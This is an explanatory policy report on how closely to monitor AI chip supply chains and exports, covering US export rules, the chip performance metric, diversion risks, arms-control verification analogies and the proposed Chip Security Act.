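# How Tightly to Monitor AI Chip Supply Chains and Compute Exports

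## AI chips, their route to the buyer and the export rules

AI chips are processors designed to do the many simultaneous calculations that artificial intelligence requires. Companies install thousands of them in data centres to train AI models and run them for users. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful ones to China and a number of other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. The aim is to limit Chinese companies' access to the computing power that frontier AI models need, for both military and civilian purposes, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

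Lawful and barred customers use the same factories, distributors and data centres, so a lawfully sold chip can end up with an unauthorised user or in an unauthorised place. The industry calls this diversion. To detect it, some people want close, comprehensive monitoring, meaning checks that cover all controlled chips, continue after the sale and give the checker direct evidence. Others prefer loose, targeted monitoring, which checks only high-risk buyers, places or quantities and relies largely on company records for the rest of the trade.

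### From the designer to the data centre

The H100 is a data-centre chip that Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, released in 2022. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the think tank IAPS, explains that a chip designer's engineers produce files describing the chip's physical layout and send them to a fabrication plant, or foundry. Nvidia's foundry for the H100 is TSMC of Taiwan. Nearly all the world's AI chips pass through TSMC, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor, and TSMC joins the memory and processor in a single package. Contract manufacturers then assemble and test the finished product; Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet. Nvidia buys the memory and pays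 the other firms for their work, so the chip is Nvidia's to sell even while other companies hold it. Nvidia and a handful of contractors keep the production records.

The chips then reach end customers through several main channels, which Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia. Some buy from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE, which mount the chips in complete machines. Others buy through distributors and resellers. The few large distributors, chiefly Arrow Electronics, Ingram Micro and TD Synnex, seldom deal directly with end customers. They supply resellers, which are smaller firms scattered around the world. Ownership changes with each sale, so an H100 that takes the longest route has five owners in turn: Nvidia, a server builder, a distributor, a reseller and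 the company that finally installs it. That company may not be the user, because most frontier AI developers do not own the chips they train and run their models on, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

Every firm on the route keeps its own records: purchase orders, invoices, the air waybill or bill of lading that travels with the freight, the carrier's tracking data, and the warehouse log of what arrived. For an export from the United States, the exporter or its freight forwarder must also file the shipment's details electronically before the goods leave. BIS, the Census Bureau and the customs service can consult those filings, but the public cannot. Officials lack a picture of where chips are today. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS's records show cumulative past shipments rather than current stock, and that the general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. The exception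 is Data Center Validated End Users, a class of pre-approved foreign operators, which must keep such logs and report twice a year.

Customs statistics are even less precise. The three international customs codes that economists use to track AI hardware also cover ordinary computer parts, and customs services apply the codes differently. In the July 2025 data behind the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, the United States recorded more than twice the value of imports from Taiwan under one code that Taiwan recorded as exports to the United States. Across all three codes together, the two countries' totals differed by about 3%. Most of the gap under the single code therefore probably came from classification, and an official who checked only that code would have counted thousands of servers as missing when they were not.

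### Who buys, and how much

The lawful trade is very large. Nvidia alone took in $107.6 billion from data-centre products, including networking equipment, in the three months to 25 October 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier. Nvidia assumed no sales of data-centre computing products to China in its forecast for the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. The same summary attributes $60.1 billion of the data-centre revenue to "hyperscale" buyers, the giant cloud and internet companies, and $47.5 billion to smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises. Sales to the second group had nearly tripled in a year.

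That second group is harder to design checks for than the hyperscalers, which are few and easy to list. The smaller AI cloud companies include CoreWeave, Nebius, Nscale, Lambda and, by Epoch AI's count, at least dozens more. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for projects that foreign governments support or facilitate in their national interest. These projects made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, though companies seem to own most of them.

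Nvidia's direct customers are a poor guide to where its chips end up. Two of them supplied 22% and 14% of its revenue in fiscal 2026, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026), but direct customers include distributors and server builders as well as cloud companies. In *Segment Information*, Nvidia attributes 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwan-headquartered customers to end customers in the United States and Europe. This figure is an estimate, even though Nvidia has the best view of the market.

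Epoch AI calculates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, with Nvidia responsible for about half the units and over 66% of the computing capacity. The capacity the industry sells each quarter doubles about every nine months. An H100 cost around $34,000 at its release, so a standard server with eight of them held about $270,000 worth of processors. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts 72% of all AI computing power since 2022 at sites in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips China makes for itself.

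### How the rules measure a chip

Export rules need a number that separates a controlled chip from an uncontrolled one. The main one is total processing performance (TPP), which combines how many operations a chip performs each second with how long the numbers in those operations are. National Law Review (2026) gives the formula as twice the peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, times the bit length:

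TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second) × (bit length)

The factor of two counts each step as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. An H100 working on 8-bit numbers performs about 989.5 trillion steps a second, or 1,979 trillion operations. This is the "dense" rate, which excludes any speedup from skipping zeros. Multiplying it by the bit length, 8, gives a TPP of 15,832. With 16-bit numbers, the chip would perform about half as many operations, but each would count twice as much, so the TPP would be about the same. The formula includes bit length so that a manufacturer cannot change a chip's rating much by quoting its speed in a different number format.

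The main control, as BIS revised it in October 2023, applies to data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. An H100 has 3.3 times that. National Law Review gives approximate figures of 36,000 for Nvidia's newer B200 and 54,000 for its B300, about 7.5 and 11 times the threshold. As chips improve, a fixed threshold covers a growing share of the market without any change to the rule.

The export rules also test a chip's performance density, which is its TPP divided by its area. This test catches some less powerful chips that a buyer could otherwise use in larger numbers. In April 2025 the government extended the controls to Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, because of how fast it exchanges data with memory and with other chips. BIS also sometimes adds up the TPP of many chips, as in its data-centre control of November 2026, which applies above 12 million TPP, or 758 H100s.

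### Licences and foreign-made chips

A licence is the government's permission for a particular transaction. The applicant tells BIS what it wants to ship, how much, to whom and for what use, and BIS may approve, refuse or attach conditions. Whether a seller needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. The rules apply to exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country.

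The location of the buyer's headquarters can matter more than the chips' destination. Under BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), a seller needs a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in Macau or in the arms-embargoed group, a list of 22 countries that includes China, Russia and Iran. A seller therefore needs a licence to supply the European subsidiary of a Chinese cloud company even if the servers never leave Europe, so checking only the delivery address is not enough.

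US law covers an H100 even if it travels from a Taiwanese factory to a buyer in a third country without entering the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States asserts jurisdiction over certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology, software or equipment. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit organisation that investigates illicit trade, describes the controlled chips as products of US inputs and technology. For advanced chips, the rule applies to every destination, and Morrison Foerster calls it a major development that BIS kept that scope in November 2026 while discarding most of an earlier worldwide licensing scheme. However, this jurisdiction does not give BIS access to a foreign company's warehouse.

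### What a seller must know

Sellers seldom see a chip's whole journey, and much of their legal liability depends on "knowledge", which has a wider meaning in the law than in ordinary speech. It includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller who strongly suspects that a customer will pass servers on to a barred user cannot excuse itself by saying it was not certain.

A red flag is a circumstance that ought to make a seller suspicious. Examples in BIS's guidance include an order that does not fit the buyer's line of business, or a freight forwarder as the final destination. Avellar and Grunewald explain that a red flag creates a duty to inquire, and that an exporter may not "self-blind" by avoiding information. The November 2026 rule goes further when the customer is a data centre. If the data centre will not or cannot show who its own customers are, the seller is presumed to have knowledge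 of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the matter before going ahead.

Suppose that a server builder sells fifty H100 servers to a distributor, the distributor sells them to a foreign reseller, and the reseller ships them to China without a licence. The reseller has broken US law, wherever it is, because the export rules still apply to the servers after they are resold. BIS can impose a civil penalty on the reseller on its own authority. For a criminal case, the Justice Department must bring an indictment and then get custody of the defendant, often by extradition. Nvidia and the server builder are not responsible for what the reseller did unless they had knowledge that it intended to divert the servers.

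American officials can easily reach the large companies at the top of the chain, but those companies bear less responsibility once someone else resells the goods. The small reseller is fully liable, but officials may be unable to inspect its books without help from its own government. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that following every chip's full paper trail is not feasible, and that document checks are best suited to confirming that US companies and their overseas subsidiaries do not themselves sell to prohibited customers.

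### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The controls have loosened as well as tightened. *2026 Annual Report* is the source for most of the steps up to February 2026.

- October 2022: BIS barred the sale to Chinese customers of chips with both high processing speed and fast connections to other chips, primarily Nvidia's A100, as *Loopholes Help Chinese Companies Get US Chips* recounts.
- October 2023: BIS extended the licence requirement to the A800 and H800, to more destinations, among them Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, and to companies with headquarters in the arms-embargoed group wherever they operate.
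- January 2025: BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide.
- April 2025: The government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China.
- May 2025: BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- August 2025: The government licensed some H20 sales to Chinese customers, from which Nvidia earned about $60 million.
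- February 2026: The government licensed small amounts of the more powerful H200 for specific Chinese customers, on condition that the chips first pass through an inspection in the United States.
- May 2026: BIS confirmed that the headquarters test of 2023 was still in force for buyers outside China.
- November 2026: BIS introduced a control on chips for data centres that provide significant computing power to companies from the arms-embargoed group or Macau, added licence requirements for five countries and formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

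### Four meanings of "tight"

People who call for tighter monitoring can mean different things. They may want wider coverage, with checks on a larger share of controlled chips. They may want more frequent checks, which can range from a seller vetting a customer once to a system testing a chip's location every hour. They may also want more intrusive checks, such as an inspector entering a data centre to read serial numbers, or checks at a particular stage, such as before the sale, in transit or after installation.

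A policy can score high on one of these and low on another. The table compares five checks from Avellar and Grunewald, with their ratings of the access each check requires. Know-your-customer checks establish who a buyer is, who owns it and what it will do with the goods. Delay-based location verification times a chip's signed reply to a server at a known location, which shows the maximum distance between the chip and the server.

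| Check | Stage | Frequency | Coverage | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced know-your-customer checks | Before export | Once per sale | Potentially every buyer | Not invasive |
| Export document checks | After shipment | Periodic | Random sample of chips | Not invasive |
| Delay-based location verification | After the chip is in use | Near-continuous | Potentially every chip that can reply | Not invasive |
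| Random requests to return a chip | After installation | At short notice | Sample of chips | Relatively invasive |
| On-site inspection | After installation | Occasional | Mainly high-risk exports | Invasive |

In these ratings, more intrusive methods are not always more effective. Avellar and Grunewald judge both on-site inspection and delay-based verification highly effective, although inspection requires entry to the building and delay-based verification requires only an exchange of signals. But delay-based verification reveals little about a chip that is still in a crate or a warehouse, where a reseller can divert it before anyone plugs it in.

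## Why civilian use makes chips hard to monitor

The five checks in that table establish who bought a chip or where it is, but not what it computes. The same H100 can analyse hospital scans one day and simulate weapons the next. Technology with both civilian and military uses is usually called "dual use". The term covers almost everything, including trucks and explosives, yet governments have limited some dual-use weapons by treaty and failed to limit others. *Dual Use Deception*, by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023), traces much of the difference to two properties of the technology.

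### Distinguishability and integration

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by what the equipment looks like, how separate military and civilian production are, where and how owners deploy the equipment, and how fast they could convert it from one use to the other. A battleship scores high because no cargo ship carries heavy guns and armour. A fermenter scores low because it can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). The harder it is to tell the two uses apart, the more information an observer needs from espionage or intrusive inspection to detect a violation.

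Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Vaynman and Volpe assess it by the technology's range of uses and the cost of each additional unit, because cheap technology spreads. Integration determines how much an inspection exposes. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns about nuclear fuel and almost nothing about the country's tanks and aircraft, but one at a drone factory may see trade secrets and the production base for weapons that the agreement does not cover.

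Governments can usually monitor a weapon that has only one of these problems. If it is easy to recognise but widely used, they can watch by satellite or confine inspectors to a few agreed places. If it is hard to recognise but rare, they can let inspectors look closely, since there is little else for them to see. Neither remedy works when a weapon is both hard to recognise and widely used (low distinguishability and high integration), because any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would reveal more than governments will accept. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" for arms control.

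They tested the idea on all 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms in the modern era. Some technologies changed character over time, so there are 29 cases.

| Distinguishability | Integration | Cases | Examples | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 2 | Long-range rockets after 1970, early satellites | Agreements on both |
| Low | Low | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology | Agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons; none on the other three |
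| High | High | 16 | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles | Many agreements, with restricted inspections or none |
| Low | High | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites after 1970 | One agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, with major verification problems |

The histories of rockets and satellites are more persuasive than the totals, since both technologies moved between rows of the table while the United States and the Soviet Union remained rivals. In 1964 the two governments discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union launched missiles and spacecraft with the same boosters from the same sites, so the Americans wanted inspectors at both civilian and military sites, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch pads. The Americans dropped their demand for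 inspections, and the two sides agreed to limit missiles in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT).

Anti-satellite weapons were harder to limit. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and both businesses and armed forces were coming to depend on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might reveal too much about American activities in space.

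A rival explanation is that the anti-satellite talks failed because relations between the superpowers collapsed at the end of 1979. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the talks had already stalled by then, and that the same governments signed a second missile agreement in June 1979. This is a fair answer, but the theory still rests on few cases. Only five fall in the dead zone, and Vaynman and Volpe coded both the technologies and the outcomes themselves.

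### Where AI chips fall

Chips are not among the 24 technologies because the dataset leaves out components and means of production. In an online appendix, Vaynman and Volpe quickly code some of the excluded technologies, and they rate both semiconductors and high-performance computers low in distinguishability and high in integration. They explain that these codings are poor evidence for the theory because governments had never seriously considered a treaty to limit semiconductors, so the lack of one doesn't show that verification was the obstacle.

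In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the same two scholars place AI in the dead zone, arguing that verifying limits on advanced models would probably require developers to disclose algorithms, training data and plans for use. That argument concerns models rather than chips, and "semiconductors" covers everything from the H100 to the parts in a washing machine. For AI chips, monitoring the physical chip and monitoring the computation it runs need to be considered separately.

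AI chips are easy to recognise. An H100 has a model name, a serial number and a known total processing performance (TPP), and nobody can turn a laptop processor into one. Thousands of them together form an industrial installation, with the power supply, cooling and networking that Daley counts among the promising features for monitoring. A single server is much easier to hide, but an official who opens the crate can still identify it.

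AI computation has none of the features that would distinguish military from civilian use. A language model that answers customers and one that sifts intercepted messages need the same kinds of calculation, on the same chips, in the same sort of building, and the operator can switch between them by loading different software. Daley writes that a monitor checking whether a training run stayed within a limit might want to know how many chips a cluster has, how they connect, how busy they are, what traffic passes between them and what the workload is. The same information would reveal how fast a country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work and how a laboratory organises its most valuable process.

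Integration is high for both. Buyers range from large cloud companies to national AI projects, and although an H100 is expensive to buy, small firms can afford to rent one.

A government can therefore reduce what it has to find out by writing rules about physical hardware. Most US chip controls already work this way, so officials have to establish where a chip is and who controls it, but not what it is computing. Designers of international agreements have taken a similar approach. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes controlling the movement of hardware and changing the hardware itself among the ways to verify what AI developers do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats locating chips as a separate task and uses the amount of computation in training as a proxy for dangerous development. Daley expects that proxy to become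 less reliable, since models can also gain abilities from extra computation after training.

Export rules that cover only the chips themselves stop working once a barred user can rent access to them. The November 2026 control on data centres that serve Chinese companies depends on who is using the chips, but the hardware looks the same whoever that is. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments could restore the distinction between military and civilian use, for example by running military AI on distinct hardware and isolated networks. That would depend on the cooperation of the armed forces being monitored, and China's have little reason to help American officials. An exporter can sell a weaker chip to a distrusted market, as Nvidia did with the H20, but although this limits the customer's computing power, it doesn't restrict how the customer uses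 it.

### From treaties to export controls

Vaynman and Volpe's theory concerns when rival governments can agree to limit their own weapons and let others check. The United States did not need China's agreement to restrict chip sales, so the controls won't necessarily fail just because chips fall in the dead zone. Of the agreements Vaynman and Volpe consider, the most similar to the chip controls are multilateral export regimes such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members restrict what they sell to outsiders. Vaynman and Volpe note that the violator in such a regime is the state that sold the goods, not the one that obtained them. They add that these regimes are difficult to use as a test of the theory because each covers many technologies and bargaining among allies also affects the result.

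Consent to access still matters under export controls, but it has to come from data-centre operators and governments in third countries, many of them friendly to the United States. Washington can make access a condition of the sale, which gives it more leverage than a treaty partner has. Buyers then weigh that condition against their commercial secrecy and the chance of buying from someone else.

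After the First World War, the victorious Allies forced Germany to accept inspections, whatever they exposed. But inspectors struggled to tell general-purpose machinery from machinery for weapons, because many of Germany's 7,000 factories could make both civilian and military goods. One firm, Rhein-Metall, produced artillery under the guise of railway work. The inspectors had to keep returning without warning. Similarly, an American inspector with the right to enter a foreign data centre could count the chips without learning much about what they were being used for.

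The theory is therefore a strong objection to monitoring computation but only a weak one to tracking chips as objects. The two can be hard to separate, though. Daley warns that a series of harmless-looking reports on chip use may reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, especially when combined with satellite images and power consumption data, and that the recipient can reanalyse stored reports later with better tools. If the inspected party fears this, it will share less information. The other side then becomes less certain and asks for more, which increases the fear.

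Technical experts cannot settle how much monitoring is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The treaty the two governments signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection.

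### How nuclear inspectors divide their effort

Nuclear safeguards are the most developed system for checking dual-use goods. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses them to verify that states without nuclear weapons keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so distinguishability is low. Integration is also low, which Vaynman and Volpe think is why governments tolerate such close inspection.

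They reject the IAEA as a model for governing AI. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more hopeful, partly because Baker is writing about chips, while they are writing about models. Baker thinks inspecting AI chips need not be harder than the nuclear verification governments accepted, if engineers first develop affordable, secure methods that protect users' data. Three years later, Daley still considered it conjecture that monitoring could keep those secrets from a hostile state.

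Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state declares all its nuclear material and inspectors check the declaration, but they check some materials more closely than others. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount at which the agency can no longer rule out a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. The agency also estimates that a state would need 7 to 10 days to turn plutonium metal into bomb components, 1 to 3 months for plutonium in used fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium.

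Inspectors visit more often where material could be turned into a weapon sooner. Their standard goal has been to detect a diversion within a month for unused material that could go straight into a weapon, within three months for such material in used fuel, and within a year for uranium that needs further enrichment. States can ask for exemptions for gram quantities in instruments. The agency also adjusts its work to each state, based partly on the state's nuclear industry and record of cooperation, and it can do less at some facilities where it has found no sign of undeclared activity.

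Complete coverage and uneven effort are therefore compatible. A government could register every controlled chip and send inspectors only to the large clusters.

The quantities and times used in nuclear safeguards are harder to set for chips. The November 2026 threshold of 758 H100s is the counterpart of a "significant quantity" of plutonium, but the amount of plutonium in a bomb follows from physics. Nobody can derive a comparable figure for chips, because the link between training computation and performance is poorly understood. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* gives this as a reason officials would struggle to decide how often to inspect. A diverted chip also works as soon as someone plugs it in, without the conversion that nuclear material needs. Training a large model takes long enough to give a monitor some warning, but checks before delivery matter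 more for chips than for nuclear fuel because an American official cannot recall a chip that has reached China.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had a safeguards agreement. According to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), IAEA inspectors visited its Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre twice a year. They saw two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, which together occupied little more than a quarter of the site. Iraq carried out most of its secret activities in undeclared buildings at the same centre, according to *Timeline Iraq* (Baute, 2004), and the weapons programme went unnoticed for a decade.

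After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave nuclear inspectors in Iraq far wider powers. They quickly located most of the nuclear material that had been under safeguards. Over the following months they also found nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that Iraq had never reported, documents from a bomb-design project, and equipment for enriching uranium with giant magnets. Earlier inspectors had tracked the declared fuel but had no warning of the rest. Baute, who directed the IAEA's Iraq office, blames a shared assumption that treaty members would keep their promises, which reduced the agency's job to verifying what each state chose to declare.

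In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to verify that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. This led to the Model Additional Protocol in 1997, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Inspectors also made more use of swipe samples, which pick up tiny particles of nuclear material, and of satellite images and intelligence from governments. Baker finds that inspections under the older agreements alone missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, and knows of no major failure where a protocol was also in force. But the protocols have a shorter record, and Baker calls them nearly untested against secret weapons work. Inspectors can also take a long time to reach a conclusion under them. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether undeclared activities existed in 60 of the 132 states with both an older agreement and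 a protocol.

Inspecting the pre-approved data-centre operators that report to BIS has the same limit as inspecting the declared part of Tuwaitha. An inspector could find every chip in its rack at the operators' sites and learn nothing about chips that a reseller sent elsewhere. Chips are easier to account for than uranium in one respect, because all Nvidia's chips start with Nvidia and a few contractors, who know how many they made, whereas Iraq produced some of its uranium from its own phosphate ore. But BIS has no full register of chip owners. With one, officials could notice a missing chip even if they had never heard of the buyer, and they could test the register by sampling installed chips.

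### A worked example of screening

How widely BIS should screen also depends on how rare diversion is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sellers make 10,000 deliveries of controlled chips in a year and buyers divert 100 of them. A screening check flags 90% of the diverted deliveries and wrongly flags 5% of the legitimate ones. BIS can screen every delivery, or only 1,000 high-risk deliveries that include 80 of the 100 diverted ones.

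| | All 10,000 deliveries | 1,000 high-risk deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Diversions in the group | 100 | 80 |
| Diversions flagged | 90 | 72 |
| Honest deliveries flagged | 495 | 46 |
| Total flags | 585 | 118 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 15% | 61% |
| Diversions missed, out of 100 | 10 | 28 |

Most flags in the full search are wrong even though the check is fairly accurate, because honest deliveries outnumber diverted ones by 99 to 1. The full search catches 18 more diversions than the targeted search but produces 467 more flags, so investigators would open about 26 extra cases for each extra diversion they found. If they had time for only 118 cases, they would find about 18 diversions by picking at random from the full search's 585 flags, compared with 72 using the targeted search.

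Better evidence would change the comparison. If the check wrongly flagged only 0.5% of honest deliveries, the full search would produce about 140 flags, of which 90 would be correct, though BIS would still have to run the check 10,000 times. Fewer false flags are the main advantage of direct evidence, such as a chip's measured location, over suspicions based on paperwork.

The example also assumes that smugglers keep using the same kinds of buyers. If they moved 40 of the 80 high-risk diversions to buyers who looked safe, the targeted search would catch only 36 of the 100, while the full search would still catch 90. Officials who never checked the other 9,000 deliveries would find fewer diversions and might conclude that the controls were working. Checking a small random sample of the low-risk deliveries would give them a chance of noticing the change.

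## The case for tracking every advanced chip

A small random sample can show officials that smugglers have changed their methods, but it finds few of the missing chips. Some American legislators would rather check every advanced chip that goes abroad, including Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, and Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat who has designed chips. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) quotes John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, as saying that the committee strongly supported making companies like Nvidia build location tracking into their chips.

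These legislators do not present tracking as a brake on exports. Cotton and Huizenga told the Commerce Secretary in March 2026 that the United States must export chips at scale while keeping smuggling down, in a letter that Cotton's office published as *Cotton, Huizenga to Lutnick* (2026). The argument for universal tracking has four premises:

1. A few thousand diverted chips can do real harm.
2. People who divert chips move to whichever route officials are not watching.
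3. Paper checks lose sight of a chip once someone resells it.
4. A check on every chip treats buyers alike and makes it safer to sell to regions that Washington distrusts.

### What the argument depends on

The case for tracking every advanced chip depends on a few thousand chips making a difference. Otherwise, officials could ignore small leaks and watch only the largest buyers. Feith (2026), in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, calls computing power the lifeblood of the AI economy and notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly complained of too few advanced chips. A general shortage doesn't prove that one small shipment matters. DeepSeek's report that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections, is better evidence. BIS's data-centre threshold is lower still, at 758 H100s. Nvidia,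 however, dismissed the known diversion in October 2026 as insignificant beside the capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026). If Nvidia is right, tracking every chip would protect very little.

If small numbers of chips do matter, coverage has to be almost complete. Suppose that data centres outside the United States hold five million controlled chips. Exempting the 1% that looked safest would leave 50,000 untracked, enough for 24 clusters the size of DeepSeek's. But with full coverage, if 0.1% of the chips stopped responding because of ordinary faults, officials would have to investigate 5,000 chips, any of which might be in China.

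The case for tracking every chip, rather than only checking a list of high-risk buyers, depends on the claim that smugglers change routes. Chris McGuire, a technology official on President Biden's National Security Council, describes such a shift in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*. Relative to the size of their economies, Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia became the world's third-, fourth-, fifth- and eighth-largest importers of AI chips. McGuire says they took over the demand that had previously gone to China. The figures are consistent with his account, but they also include chips for lawful data centres and for Chinese companies that rent computing power without smuggling anything, so they can't be used to measure how much of the growth was diversion. If smugglers mostly kept to the same few countries and types of buyer, targeted checks would catch nearly as many chips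 at a much lower cost.

There is stronger evidence that paper checks can fail. Avellar and Grunewald concluded that following every chip's full paper trail is infeasible, and visual checks can fail too. Cotton and Huizenga's letter cites an indictment of Super Micro employees, whom prosecutors accuse of smuggling billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China. To fool auditors, the accused allegedly built dummy servers, loosened the labels on the real ones with hair dryers and stuck them on the dummies, which would then have passed a check of labels against an invoice.

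Tim Fist, of the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, told Reuters that BIS has no idea which exported chips to investigate first. Location checks would show BIS only which country a chip is roughly in, but Fist argues that this is enough to separate chips that have very likely stayed in place from those that need a closer look. This sorting would add little if stricter vetting before the sale could stop most diversion.

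The claim that tracking makes exports safer is partly a prediction about American policy. A seller might accept tracking in return for easier access to a market such as Malaysia, but the US government could require tracking and keep the restrictions. Exporters would then lose much of the benefit, while the security argument would be unaffected. Equal treatment is a question of fairness that evidence about smuggling cannot settle.

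The case for tracking also depends on a check that is hard to fool and on officials who act on the results. Cotton and Huizenga concede that no tool is foolproof.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the widest chip licensing scheme the United States has tried. It required licences worldwide, with exceptions that depended on the buyer's country, and relied on the quantity of chips rather than their location.

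The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Britain, Germany and Taiwan. Companies headquartered in those places could buy chips for use there without a numerical limit. The bottom tier consisted of arms-embargoed countries and Macau, for which BIS would normally refuse a licence. Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland and Singapore, were in the middle tier.

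Each country in the middle tier could receive chips with a combined TPP of 790 million from 2025 to 2027, about 50,000 H100s. Several exceptions softened this cap:

- A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, and these chips did not count towards the country's cap.
- A company from the middle tier that met strict security standards could obtain up to about 320,000 H100s' worth for one country by the end of 2027.
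- A large cloud company from the top tier could build in many countries under a single approval if it kept at least 75% of its AI computing power in top-tier countries and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States.

The caps limited how many chips could lawfully enter a country, and therefore how many a smuggler could easily find there. But they provided no information about where chips sold to ordinary buyers went afterwards. The small-order exception was an obvious route for diversion. Ten shell companies could together have ordered about 17,000 H100s a year if their sellers failed to notice that they were connected.

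Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration's BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. It is therefore unknown whether the caps would have reduced diversion.

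Five days earlier, Cotton had introduced a different kind of universal control, the *Chip Security Act* (2025). Its preamble argues that better detection of smuggling would allow more flexible export controls, with larger and faster shipments to more countries. A country could then buy more chips if it accepted checks on them.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress has considered several versions of the Act. The table compares Cotton's bill with the version in Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which he proposed in June 2026 as an addition to the House's annual defence bill. "Commerce" means the Commerce Department.

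| Clause | Cotton's bill, May 2025 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | Chips and computers in the export-control categories for advanced computing | Similar categories, but only products designed or marketed for data centres; no central processors or network switches |
| What the check must establish | The chip's location | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern" |
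| Permitted methods | Software, firmware, hardware or physical measures that verify location | On-site audits, company attestations, signals to a trusted server, or other methods Commerce accepts |
| Deadline | 180 days after enactment | Report to Congress in 210 days, draft rule in 270, final rule and requirement in one year |
| Duty to report | Licence holders must report credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | Commerce may require reports when a check fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted |
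| Later assessments | Within one year; Commerce must then require any further measures it finds appropriate | Within two years, then annually for three; Commerce may require further measures |

Both versions call for techniques that are feasible on the day the Act becomes law, so Commerce would not have to wait for a new generation of chips. If the President signed the Act on 31 December 2026, Cotton's deadline would fall at the end of June 2027 and Huizenga's at the end of December 2027.

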